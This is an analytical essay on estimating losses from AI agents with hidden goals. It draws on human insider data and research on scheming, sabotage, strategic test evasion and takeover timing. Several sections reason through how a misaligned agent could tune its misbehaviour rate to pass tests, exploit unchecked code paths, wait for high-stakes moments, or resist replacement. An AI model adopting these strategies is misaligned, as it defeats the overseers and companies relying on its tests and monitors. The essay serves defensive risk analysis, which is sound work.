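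*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who reads the defender's set-up before choosing how to attack. The paper calls this assumption conservative, and for a private company it is, because most people who send it hostile emails know less about its defences than that. The paper's main caveat is that nobody has measured the attacker's aims, costs or capability. It uses different types of attacker as stress tests and doesn't estimate how common each type is. A company could do the same for prompt injection by calculating its loss from a crude attacker, a persistent one and one who knows the company's filters.

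### An agent that knows the defence from inside

The assumption that the attacker has read the set-up may be accurate for an agent with its own goals. Such an agent's instructions often list what it may and may not do, and during ordinary work it learns which actions need approval and which go through without comment. It can learn this without making any hostile attempts that the company could count.

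The agent may also have written part of the defence. If a company uses a coding agent to build its monitoring software, another copy of the same model could recognise the weak points, and a disloyal agent could leave one on purpose. The company then cannot treat the monitor's detection rate as a fixed property of the software. The rate may be high for the mistakes the company tested it on and close to zero for the act the agent is planning.

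An agent that can search a company's files may find its risk assessment. Suppose the assessment ranks payment fraud first, so the company checks every payment but only one code change in 20. An agent looking for a way to do harm now knows that 95% of code changes go unchecked. This is Brown and Cox's self-defeating estimate. The company can reduce the problem by keeping the document away from its agents. A developer that publishes its assessments has less control, because later models may learn from them in training.

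An agent can also be wrong about the defence, as the Hugging Face agents were when they tried to get past a check that didn't exist. DHS's point about expected consequences therefore applies to agents too. An estimator needs to know what the agent believes about the defence, because an agent that wrongly believes nobody is watching may act when a better-informed one would not.

### The rate of misconduct as a choice

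Even an agent that can't tell tests from real work may be able to adjust how often it misbehaves. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe a developer that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. They point out that a safety argument based on a fixed rate of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code 1% of the time, assumes that a misaligned assistant doesn't act strategically.

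Their set-up lets us calculate how much this assumption matters. With a fixed rate of 1%, a misaligned assistant that passed the tests would write insecure code about 100 times in real use, but its chance of passing is only 0.004%, so the expected number of harmful acts in real use is 0.004. If the assistant instead knows roughly how many tests there are, it can choose the rate that produces the most insecure code in real use, which is about 0.1%. It then has a 37% chance of passing and would write insecure code about ten times if it passed, so the expected number rises to about 3.7, roughly 850 times as many.

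Further testing also affects the two assistants differently. If the developer runs 10,000 tests, the expected number of harmful acts from the assistant with the fixed rate falls to practically nothing. The strategic assistant lowers its rate to about 0.01%, and its expected number falls only tenfold, to about 0.37. The extra tests still reduce the loss, because the strategic assistant has to misbehave less often to pass them. But a company that assumed a fixed rate would greatly overestimate the benefit.

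Against an opponent like this, it is worth paying for protections that work whichever route the agent takes. Brown and Cox recommend making infrastructure more resilient instead of guessing where the next attack will come. For an agent, that could mean narrower permissions, or backups it can't reach. A separate backup would have limited the damage at PocketOS whether the deletion was a mistake or a deliberate attack, and the company wouldn't have needed to estimate the probability of either.

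### Where the argument weakens

All of this matters less if the opponent doesn't plan well. Paté-Cornell and Guikema acknowledge that people often break the rules of rational choice that their model uses. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorist groups are generally ineffective and often sabotage themselves, because their members mainly want status and company. If that is right, past behaviour may be a better guide to what such groups will do than a calculation of their best move.

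Many of today's agents also look more like poor planners than strategists. The PocketOS agent used the first credential that seemed to solve its problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro often noted that it might be in a test and then interfered with the experiment anyway. If an agent acts on impulse, its rate of harm won't depend much on the defence, so a company can measure that rate and multiply by it in the usual way. The same is true if the agent's aims change from one session to the next, or if it knows nothing about the defence beyond its current task.

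Kovařík and colleagues list what a model needs to undermine its tests strategically: undesirable objectives, the ability to reason strategically, and enough awareness of its situation. An estimator can look for evidence of each and give the strategic case more weight as the evidence grows. In the example with three systems, if the harmful events are otherwise alike, a company that expects fewer than one in six to come from a strategist should still concentrate its controls where accidents do the most damage.

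A company can also test whether its agents adapt to monitoring. It could give them the same task, with an opportunity to misbehave, under different descriptions of the monitoring, and compare how often they misbehave and by which route. A fixed rate is a reasonable approximation if the rate is, say, 2% under every description, but not if the agents switch to routes described as unmonitored. An agent that recognises the test could hide its response, so a change in behaviour would be stronger evidence than no change.

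However, an agent can become adapted to a defence without reasoning about it. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different. They cite an OpenAI model whose developers penalised it for deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning while continuing to misbehave, because training had selected for misconduct that the monitor missed. An estimator should therefore be wary of a low rate of misconduct measured by a monitor that the developer also used in training, even if the agent seems too impulsive to plan around the monitor.

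## What the records of human insiders show

An insider is someone with authorised access who can use it to harm the organisation. Companies and governments have always employed some people who know their defences and turn against them, and there are far more records of these human insiders than of AI agents with their own goals. The records help in judging the size of losses and in seeing how known cases can mislead an estimator, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that a model has a hidden goal.

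### Spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research group in the US Defense Department, has spent about 30 years building a database of Americans who spied on their own country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in it, using mostly press reports, biographies and other public sources. Where the evidence was clear, the database includes some people who defected, died or made a plea bargain before a court could convict them of espionage.

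| How long the spying lasted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing any information | 54 | 26% |
| Less than one year | 38 | 18% |
| One to five years | 61 | 29% |
| Five years or more | 56 | 27% |

Walter Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, were among the longest-serving spies, working for Cuba for 30 years. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited them in the late 1970s and told Kendall to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. He became an analyst at the State Department with a Top Secret clearance. He usually memorised information or took notes, and Gwendolyn, who never had access, wrote it up. They took no payment. An FBI agent posing as a Cuban caught them in 2009.

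Outsiders like Gwendolyn often relied on an accomplice with access to classified information. Of the 62 people who held no security clearance when they began, 21 did so.

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people. Another 52 acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, as the Myerses did, and 27 mainly because they resented how someone had treated them, usually at work. About 58% volunteered. The rest were recruited, about a third of them by friends or relatives rather than a foreign intelligence service.

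Long spying careers seem to have become rarer. They make up 37% of the cases that began before 1980 but only 18% of those that began in 1990 or later. Part of this fall, which Herbig calls heartening, is probably an artefact. The data end in 2015, so someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years. The data also omit anyone who began in, say, 1995 and escaped notice. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier edition that covered 150 people, could not have included the Myerses, who had by then been spying undetected for more than 20 years.

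### Fraudsters and saboteurs

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases of fraud by people against the organisations they work for. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked examiners around the world to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and received 2,402 usable answers. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. The mean loss was about $1.46 million, or 14 times the median, even though ACFE had capped the most extreme losses before averaging.

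An expected loss is an average, so estimating it requires the mean. A company that expected one such fraud every ten years would estimate its annual loss at about $146,000 using the mean, but about $10,000 using the median.

Frauds that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of about $1.12 million. Longer frauds have more time to grow, but the people who commit them also tend to be more senior. The median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for an ordinary employee, and took more than three times as much per month. ACFE writes that each additional month a fraud goes undetected adds $9,400 to the loss. That figure comes from comparing different frauds, so it doesn't show how much a company would save by catching a particular fraud a month earlier.

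Losses also rise with the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 | 12 months |

The median durations are the same, so groups seem to take more money in a similar time. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. The effect looks larger in the medians than in the means. For a group of three, the median loss is $108,000 per person, about twice the figure for someone acting alone. The mean is about $933,000 per person, only a third higher than for someone acting alone, and it is lower if the group has more than three members. Some large frauds may also need several people, in which case the size of the fraud explains the size of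 the group.

Sabotage follows a different pattern. In 2005, the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged their organisations' computer systems. Most of the saboteurs acted after a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, and most had already behaved in ways that worried colleagues. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked, and many used accounts or back doors that their employers had failed to close.

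### The insiders nobody caught

All three collections contain only identified insiders. Herbig acknowledges that other spies have undoubtedly gone undetected. ACFE accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. This is a form of survivorship bias, in which the available cases differ systematically from the missing ones.

Suppose 100 careless insiders each steal $100,000, and 100 careful ones each steal $1 million. Investigators catch 90% of the careless insiders and 10% of the careful ones. The records then contain 90 careless insiders and 10 careful ones, with an average loss of $190,000, while the true average is $550,000. An analyst who studied the records would also conclude that careful insiders are rare, although they are half of the total.

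ACFE also asked each examiner for their largest case, which biases the median in the other direction, upward. Of the responding examiners, 29% had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years. If every examiner had investigated exactly 20 and reported the largest, the median reported loss would be around the 97th percentile of the frauds they had investigated. The $104,000 median is therefore probably too high for a typical detected fraud, and it could be too high or too low for frauds in general.

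The collections also don't show how many honest people had the same access, so we can't use them to calculate how likely an employee is to turn against an employer. ACFE reports that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, but that figure is the examiners' opinion rather than a calculation from the cases.

### One malicious employee in 10,000

Even a good test for malicious employees produces mostly false alarms if such employees are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, one of whom is malicious. A test catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The company should expect these results:

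*malicious employees flagged: 1 × 90% = 0.9*

*innocent employees flagged: 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100*

So the test flags about 100 innocent people for the one real case, and a person it flags has less than a 1% chance of being malicious. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would leave about one innocent person flagged by both and raise that chance to about 45%, but few companies have even one test this accurate.

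The same arithmetic applies to monitoring AI agents. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, a company with 10,000 sessions a day will have about 100 false alarms a day. If each one takes half an hour to check, that is 50 hours of work a day. The company may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more harmful sessions through.

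A developer can test the same model for a hidden goal many times, whereas an employer can't keep repeating a test on an employee who remembers the previous attempts. Suppose a test flags a model with a hidden goal 90% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. In 100 independent runs, it would flag the model with the hidden goal about 90 times and the harmless one about once, so the developer could easily tell them apart. Repeating the test won't help, though, if the model recognises it.

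### The case for treating an AI agent as an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as insider risks. They rely on the official US definition, which requires authorised access and an act that damages national security. The definition covers accidents as well as deliberate harm, so a model can meet it without any motive. Models already have authorised access, since the Defense Department has put them on classified networks. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to evade oversight. Yet many insider-risk policies apply only to "a person" or "personnel".

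Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, call the risk from AI agents "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is a good argument for including AI agents in insider-risk programmes, since a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaks it. It is a much weaker basis for estimating losses, because two insiders with the same access can differ greatly in how likely they are to misuse it and in what would stop them. Pistillo and colleagues also note that misconduct in a test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in use.

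*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) makes a more cautious comparison. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggests that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". It then compares people and AI systems on characteristics including intent, outside influence, concealment, timing and access. Under this definition, insiders are a small minority. The UK's National Protective Security Authority has used a much broader definition since 2023, which counts everyone with access or inside knowledge as an insider. Anyone who uses a source's figure for the prevalence of insiders therefore has to check whom that source counted.

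### Access and motive

The comparison between human insiders and AI agents holds best for access. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Rank is only a rough measure of access, but the pattern makes sense because senior people can approve larger payments and override controls. A company can make a better estimate for an agent by listing exactly what the agent can read, change and spend.

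The records are less useful for predicting how quickly an agent could do damage. People tend to collect permissions as they change roles (privilege creep), and ACFE found a median loss of $50,000 for fraudsters in their first year and $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. An agent may have broad access on its first day, and it can act much faster than a person. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, for example. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will take months to cause a large loss, as people usually do.

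The motives of human insiders are a poor guide to those of AI agents. Agents don't have personal debts, and the share of spies who wanted money doesn't indicate how often training produces a hidden goal. Gemini models sometimes sabotaged simulated work after a project lead overruled them or a document recommended replacing them, which loosely resembles the cases in the CERT study. But removing one sentence from the replacement scenario nearly eliminated the sabotage, and a human grudge would rarely depend so much on wording.

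Those tests also weaken one of Martin and Mercer's conclusions. In early 2025, they thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile just because its operator planned to shut it down, since models at the time were not self-aware. The later tests suggest that a model can react to the prospect of being replaced, at least in a simulation, whether or not it is self-aware.

One way around the problem of motive is to assume that the AI is misaligned. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on human insiders with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case makes this assumption and argues that monitoring and other controls would catch or contain any harm. An estimator can use the same approach to work out the loss if a hidden goal exists, but still has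 to multiply that loss by the probability of a hidden goal to get an expected loss.

The comparison also showed that the RobotCorp case left out an AI that helps an outsider get into the company's systems, which the guidance on human insiders treats as a normal part of the problem. About 42% of the spies in Herbig's study had been recruited, and Martin and Mercer think the most harmful human insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group. An agent with its own goals might also cooperate with an outsider if that served its goals. Adding separate estimates of the losses from hijacked agents and from agents with their own goals could miss such cases.

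### Vetting

According to ACFE, employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. About 56% of all the fraudsters had therefore passed a check. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports that 88% of fraudsters passed their checks, but that figure leaves out the 36% who were not checked.

Neither figure shows that background checks don't work. Suppose 1,000 people who would commit fraud apply for jobs, and checks lead employers to reject 900. The other 100 get jobs and steal. Nearly all of them will have passed a check, because employers rejected those who failed. A check that stops 90% of fraudsters could therefore leave the same record among those hired as a check that stops none. To tell the two checks apart, researchers would need to know what happened to the rejected applicants.

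AI developers face the same problem when they judge their tests by what goes wrong later. They usually retrain or hold back a model that fails the tests badly, so most models that cause harm in use will have passed. That alone doesn't show that the tests are useless.

Chu goes further, arguing that no evaluation before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", the survey's term for an agent whose goals went wrong in training. Chu compares it to an employee who seems loyal but has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's aims. But the conclusion follows from the definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly under evaluation, so it doesn't establish how many models with bad goals would pass. In the study by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, the investigators caught all three sabotaging models they examined.

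Vetting should work better for AI than for people in one respect. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their organisations after joining, so even a perfect background check would have missed them. A model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so any hidden goal it learned in training is already there when the developer tests it, and the developer can run far more tests than any employer could. But an agent's instructions, stored notes and tools may change after deployment, and the company needs to retest the whole agent when they do.

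### Deterrence and recovery

People who steal from an employer risk their job, reputation and freedom. Organisations dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in ACFE's study and referred 54% of the cases to the police. Most of the spies in Herbig's study went to prison. Nobody can tell from these records how much punishment deters, because they don't include the people it deterred.

A company can't fine an agent or send it to prison, but it can shut the agent down or ask the developer to retrain the model. That may deter an agent whose goal depends on staying in use, though the agent may wait for a better opportunity instead of giving up. The threat wouldn't deter an agent that didn't expect to be caught, or whose goal was complete once it had acted.

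The lack of a human culprit may also affect the final loss. In ACFE's study, 15% of organisations recovered all their losses and another 29% recovered part of them. Some of that money presumably came from the fraudsters. An agent has no assets to claim against, so a company would have to trace the money or seek compensation from the developer. Recovery rates for human fraud are therefore a poor guide to how much a company would recover after a loss caused by an agent.

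### Warning signs and tips

In 84% of ACFE's cases, the fraudster showed at least one of 20 warning signs. The most common was living beyond their means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%). The study doesn't compare fraudsters with honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles or go through a divorce, so it doesn't show how well these signs predict fraud. If 42% of honest staff showed at least one sign, seeing one would only double someone's chance of being a fraudster, say from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Martin and Mercer say that specialists still struggle to find reliable predictors for people, and that knowing what to look for in an AI is even harder.

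Most of ACFE's warning signs don't apply to an agent, but a company can log every command an agent runs and often much of its reasoning, which is far more than it could know about an employee. However, a model may have learned what investigators look for. Martin and Mercer point out that its training data probably include every well-known insider case. The public record covers, for example, the notes Kendall Myers took home and the sting that caught him.

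Companies may find it harder to replace their staff's habit of noticing things. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Automated monitoring of transactions and data uncovered only about 3%.

A company that replaces most of a department with agents loses many of the people who might have reported something odd. Customers and suppliers, who gave about a third of the tips in ACFE's study, can still complain about a wrong invoice, but they won't see most of what happens inside the company. Other agents might report misconduct if the company gave them a way to do so, and agents in simulations have sometimes exposed wrongdoing without being asked. But they are less dependable if they run on the same model as the agent that is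 misbehaving. At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

### A human insider is one person

A human insider who wants help has to find someone willing and risk being reported. About half of the frauds in ACFE's study had only one perpetrator. Copies of one model may already share a goal, so they might cooperate without having to recruit each other. ACFE's figures for groups can't be used to predict the losses such copies could cause, because the members of those groups were separate people who had to agree to take part.

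Removing a human insider can also be less disruptive than removing an AI agent. When the FBI arrested the Myerses, their spying ended, and the State Department could keep its other analysts at work. A company that finds a hidden goal in one agent has to assume that the other copies share it, so it may have to stop using the model. The estimate should include the cost of doing without the model, even if the agent stole nothing.

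In another way, an agent is easier to remove than a person. Ten of the spies without clearance in Herbig's study relied on secrets they remembered from earlier access. Harold Nicholson, a former CIA officer, contacted the Russians from prison through his son. An agent that loses its access doesn't keep the company's secrets unless it has already copied them elsewhere or the developer has trained a later model on them. Closing an agent's accounts promptly should therefore achieve more than closing a departing employee's, provided the company also finds any extra credentials the agent has collected.

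## Patience, timing and the size of the loss

An agent with its own goals, like an insider, can choose when to act. The basic estimate doesn't account for this because it uses fixed numbers for the chance of success and the loss per success. Both vary from day to day, so an opponent that waits for a good day will do more damage than average values would imply.

### Waiting for better odds

Brown and Cox describe an attacker whose chance of success changes daily and who strikes only when that chance passes a threshold. A patient attacker, who sets the threshold close to 100%, waits longer than an impatient one with a lower threshold but is more likely to succeed when they strike. The "probability that attack succeeds, given that it occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences.

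How patient an attacker should be depends on how likely it is to lose its opportunity by waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gets one opportunity to attack in each period, and that its probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees this probability before deciding whether to attack. It can attack only once, and if it waits, its operator replaces it before the next period with probability *h*. It cares only about succeeding.

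Let *V* be the chance of eventual success if the agent waits. It should strike whenever today's chance is above *V*, so *V* is also its threshold. If the agent survives to the next period, there is a probability *V* that the new chance falls below the threshold. The agent then waits again, which is worth *V*. Otherwise it strikes, with an average chance of success of (1 + *V*)/2. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives (1 + *V*²)/2, so

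*V = (1 − h) × (1 + V²) ÷ 2*

The last three columns show what would happen to 100 such agents.

| Chance of replacement each period | Threshold | Average chance of success when it strikes | Succeed | Fail | Replaced before striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 88 | 6 | 6 |

A company that tested its defences at random times would measure a 50% success rate in all three cases. But more patient agents succeed more often and give the defender fewer early warnings, because failed attempts are the main warning. The least patient of these agents fail more than once for every two successes, while the most patient fail about once for every 14.

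A quiet period is also less reassuring if the opponent is patient. An agent with a threshold of 0.87 has about a 49% chance of passing up five opportunities in a row, compared with about 0.1% for an agent with a threshold of 0.27. Five quiet periods would therefore nearly rule out the impatient agent but only about halve the odds of the patient one, even if neither could recognise a test.

The illustration assumes that failing is no worse for the agent than being replaced. If a failed attempt would lead the developer to search for the same goal in other models, the agent has a reason to wait for even better odds. The illustration also assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. An overconfident agent would fail more often.

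### Waiting for higher stakes

An agent can also wait until there is more to take. Suppose a company's payment agent could steal $10,000 on 99 days in 100 and $10 million on the other day, when the company makes a large purchase. A theft at a random time costs, on average,

*0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $109,900*

If the agent chooses when to steal, the theft costs $10 million, about 91 times as much, even though the agent's permissions and skill are the same.

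The company may replace the agent before a large payment arrives, though. If the chance of replacement is 10% each day, the agent has only a 9% chance of still being in use when a large payment arrives, and the expected loss is about $917,000. If the daily chance is 1%, the expected loss is about $5 million. Both figures assume that the theft always succeeds. Frequent replacement therefore greatly reduces the expected loss, provided the new model doesn't have the same goal.

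But frequent replacement does little to make this agent impatient. Even with a 50% chance of replacement each day, an agent that wants as much money as possible would value waiting at about $99,000 and stealing now at $10,000. The small theft would be the better choice only if the daily chance of replacement exceeded about 91%.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied this choice for a country that has found a secret way into a rival's computers. They define the method's "persistence" as the chance that it will still work next year if the country doesn't use it, and its "stealth" as the chance that it will still work if the country does. Waiting is the better choice when persistence is high, stealth is low and a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

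In the worked example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Using the secret halves its chance of lasting another year, and a gain next year counts for 10% less than the same gain now. If an unused secret has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, the country should use it whatever the stakes. If an unused secret is certain to last, the country should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. If the stakes instead double with each number on the die, from 1 to 32, the same formula raises the threshold to a roll of 5.

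When the stakes are constant, an attacker gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who should use them as soon and for as long as they can. Many long human frauds probably fit this pattern better than one of waiting to strike when the stakes are high, because the fraudsters took money unnoticed for years. An AI agent whose thefts go unnoticed also has little need to wait.

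The model also implies that defenders shouldn't judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. A company with three years of small losses may have seen only the opponents who don't wait. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), an earlier paper about spies and other means of surprise, warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

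A company can make this worse by rewarding good behaviour with more access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. If a company raises an agent's payment limit after each quarter without a problem, an agent that plans to defect can get a higher limit by behaving well first. A fixed limit, or a second approval for any very large payment, reduces what the agent can gain by waiting.

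A hijacker can also choose its moment if it can tell how much is at stake. An outsider may learn from the news that a company is about to complete an acquisition, and an instruction planted in an agent's stored notes can be written to take effect only when a particular kind of task arrives. But outsiders usually know less about a company's payments than an agent that handles them. They also risk losing access if they wait, because planted text that works today may fail after the next change of model or filter. This low persistence favours striking early. An estimator should therefore allow for deliberate timing in both cases, but should usually make a larger allowance for an agent with its own goals.

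However, the best time for the agent to act isn't always when the company would lose the most. An agent that wants to influence how a developer trains future models might ignore a $10 million payment and wait for a chance to change the training data. The estimator then has to work out when the agent could most easily advance its own goal, and how much the company would lose if it did.

### Whether an agent can wait

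Patience may seem implausible for today's agents. A session may last only minutes, the next may begin with no memory of it, and the developer may replace the model within months. An agent that forgets each session can't watch a company for weeks, as a human insider can.

But an agent doesn't need a memory to act only under certain conditions. A model could have a fixed disposition to behave well unless a large theft is possible and detection seems unlikely. It would check these conditions afresh in each session, and in nearly all sessions it would behave well.

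*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The model has to check repeatedly whether the time has come to act. It could store the conclusion that it should behave well for now, or work it out again when needed as part of its ordinary reasoning. Either way, it doesn't have to remember previous sessions.

Running many sessions also makes it less risky for the model to wait for a better opportunity. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day on one model and keeps the model for about 180 days, so the chance of replacement is about 1 in 180,000 per session. If each session brings a fresh opportunity like those in the first illustration, the threshold rises to about 99.7%. Even so, the model would on average find an opportunity that good within about 300 sessions, or less than a day. If the company's controls keep every opportunity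 below the threshold, running more sessions won't create one above it.

Carlsmith also points out that a model may learn during training to measure time in steps or words of text rather than by the calendar, so a week between a user's messages might not register. The length of a session is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a model's goals extend.

Recognising the right moment is harder. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of what that person sees. A model that waits too long gives people time to improve their defences, and it may do useful safety work for them in the meantime. A model that spends too much effort looking for opportunities does its assigned work less well, and training may penalise it for that.

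Some experimental evidence suggests that current models are bad at waiting. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one session of a misaligned model left a note in the agent's stored memory. A later session that inherited the note tried the harmful act in 72% of replays that offered a suitable opportunity, but also in 32% of those that didn't. If only one session in 100 offered a real opportunity, about 98% of the attempts would come at the wrong time. That agent would probably give itself away long before a real opportunity came, although it hid the act from the user in about half of its successful runs.

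The Hugging Face agents were more selective. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models each agent's decision to attack as a choice of when to stop waiting. In the model, an agent attacks only if it is confident enough that the scorer will check how it got its answer. The confidence it needs depends on how much an attack could help and how risky it seems. In the incident, a steady minority attacked for about 30 hours, and then most of the agents on the message board joined within a day. Graber attributes the jump to public discoveries that made an attack seem more useful. This matters even if the agents weren't planning an ambush. Many ran for only a few days, yet a large group held back and then acted when conditions changed.

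### When replacement is coming

A model that expects to be replaced could instead act early. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a scenario in which a newly trained model is "on a clock", because its developer will soon train it further and a competitor may release a stronger one. If its successors are likely to have different goals, the model may prefer a poor chance of success now to no chance later. A model whose goals vary from one prompt to the next may have even less time, since it can rely only on the current session. Such an early attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it that the danger was real.

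*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a formal model in which waiting never helps. The agent faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step and values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Staying under human control is worth about 50 steps of reward to it. Seizing control is worth 99 steps minus a penalty for the attempt, so the agent should seize control immediately if the penalty is less than about 49 steps. But the model assumes that an attempt always succeeds, which removes the main reason for waiting.

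The essay *Can the AI afford to wait* allows for failed attempts and suggests that a model would weigh how fast its chance of success is improving against how fast training is likely to change its goal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success now, rising by five percentage points a month, and a 30% chance each month that the developer replaces it or changes its goal. Its best plan is to act after two months, with a 15% chance of success. Of 100 such models, 7 would succeed, 42 would fail and 51 would never act. If that monthly chance is only 2%, the best plan is to wait 19 months, until success is certain. Then 68 would succeed, none would fail and 32 would never act.

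The risk of replacement can lead to clumsy attempts, but only in some conditions. The payment agent stayed patient despite a high risk of replacement because the large payment was worth 1,000 times the small one. The model in the last example becomes impatient because its odds of success improve too slowly.

Replacement also matters less to a model that expects its successors to share its goals. In the first illustration, suppose the agent values a successor's success 80% as much as its own, and the successor would follow the same plan. A 50% chance of replacement then has the same effect as a 10% chance would otherwise have, and the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.63. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* agrees and counts this as a reason for pessimism, because such a model would lie low.

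Carlsmith imagines a model, GPT-6, that can never escape its developer's control, although GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6 has a reason to help GPT-8 only if it can influence its successors' goals or if they will have similar goals anyway. A model that cares only about the next six months gains nothing from an opportunity a year away. A model with a modest goal may also prefer a small, certain gain now to a slim chance of a huge one.

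Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an early misaligned model may be unable to count on its successors. Their goals might differ, especially if the developer changed the training data, and a model that cares about its own survival would gain nothing from a successor with similar goals. The essay describes an imaginary model that finds security flaws but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught. It still sabotages safety research when it seems unlikely to be caught, and then a more capable model replaces it. The essay suggests offering such models payment for revealing their goals, as an alternative to attempting a takeover or waiting.

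Most of this debate is about AI taking over a developer or the world, but an agent could cause a company a loss with much less. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that agents from February and March 2026 couldn't have hidden a large rogue operation from an active investigation. Several models have come out in the months since, and stealing from one customer or corrupting one database might not require a large operation. A model with no chance of a takeover during its months in use could still find a good moment to do either.

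The calculations also assume that agents reason well about their own future. Even governments get this wrong. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but other countries then invested in their own production, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

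Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how common such mistakes would be among AI systems. One expected some models to strike too early and others to wait too long. Another expected a model to be fairly rational by the time it had even a 5% chance of taking over. The first view seems to fit the agents companies use now better, since many recorded cases look impulsive. But that evidence is biased towards impulsive agents, because a patient one would have left less of a record.

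Early failures help defenders only if they lead to the right repair. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training away easily noticed kinds of misaligned model may leave the kinds that are harder to spot. In the payment example, suppose the model has a 1% chance of being an impatient thief and a 1% chance of being a patient one. Ignoring replacement, the expected loss is 1% of $109,900 plus 1% of $10 million, or about $101,100. If the developer finds and removes every impatient thief, the probability of a hidden goal falls by about half, but the expected loss falls only to $100,000.

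## Correlated losses across copies of one model

The calculations so far mostly treat one agent at a time. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model also needs to know whether they would do harm separately or together. The answer doesn't change the expected number of harmful events, but it can greatly change the chance of a very large loss.

The usual measure is the correlation, ρ. For two copies, it is 0 if one copy's conduct gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always do the same thing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which models agents built on one base model, interprets values in between as the probability that all the copies share one outcome rather than acting independently.

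### The variance of the number of harmful events

Suppose each of *N* copies has a probability *p* of causing one harmful event in a year. The expected number of events is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The variance is the sum of the copies' separate variances, *p*(1 − *p*) each, plus a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each copy paired with each of the other *N* − 1. Adding these gives

*variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]*

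If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of an event, the expected number of events is 1. If the copies are independent, the chance of ten or more events is about one in ten million. If they always act together, there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 events and a 99.9% chance of none. Even a correlation of 0.01 between copies multiplies the variance by about 11, because it applies to each of about half a million pairs.

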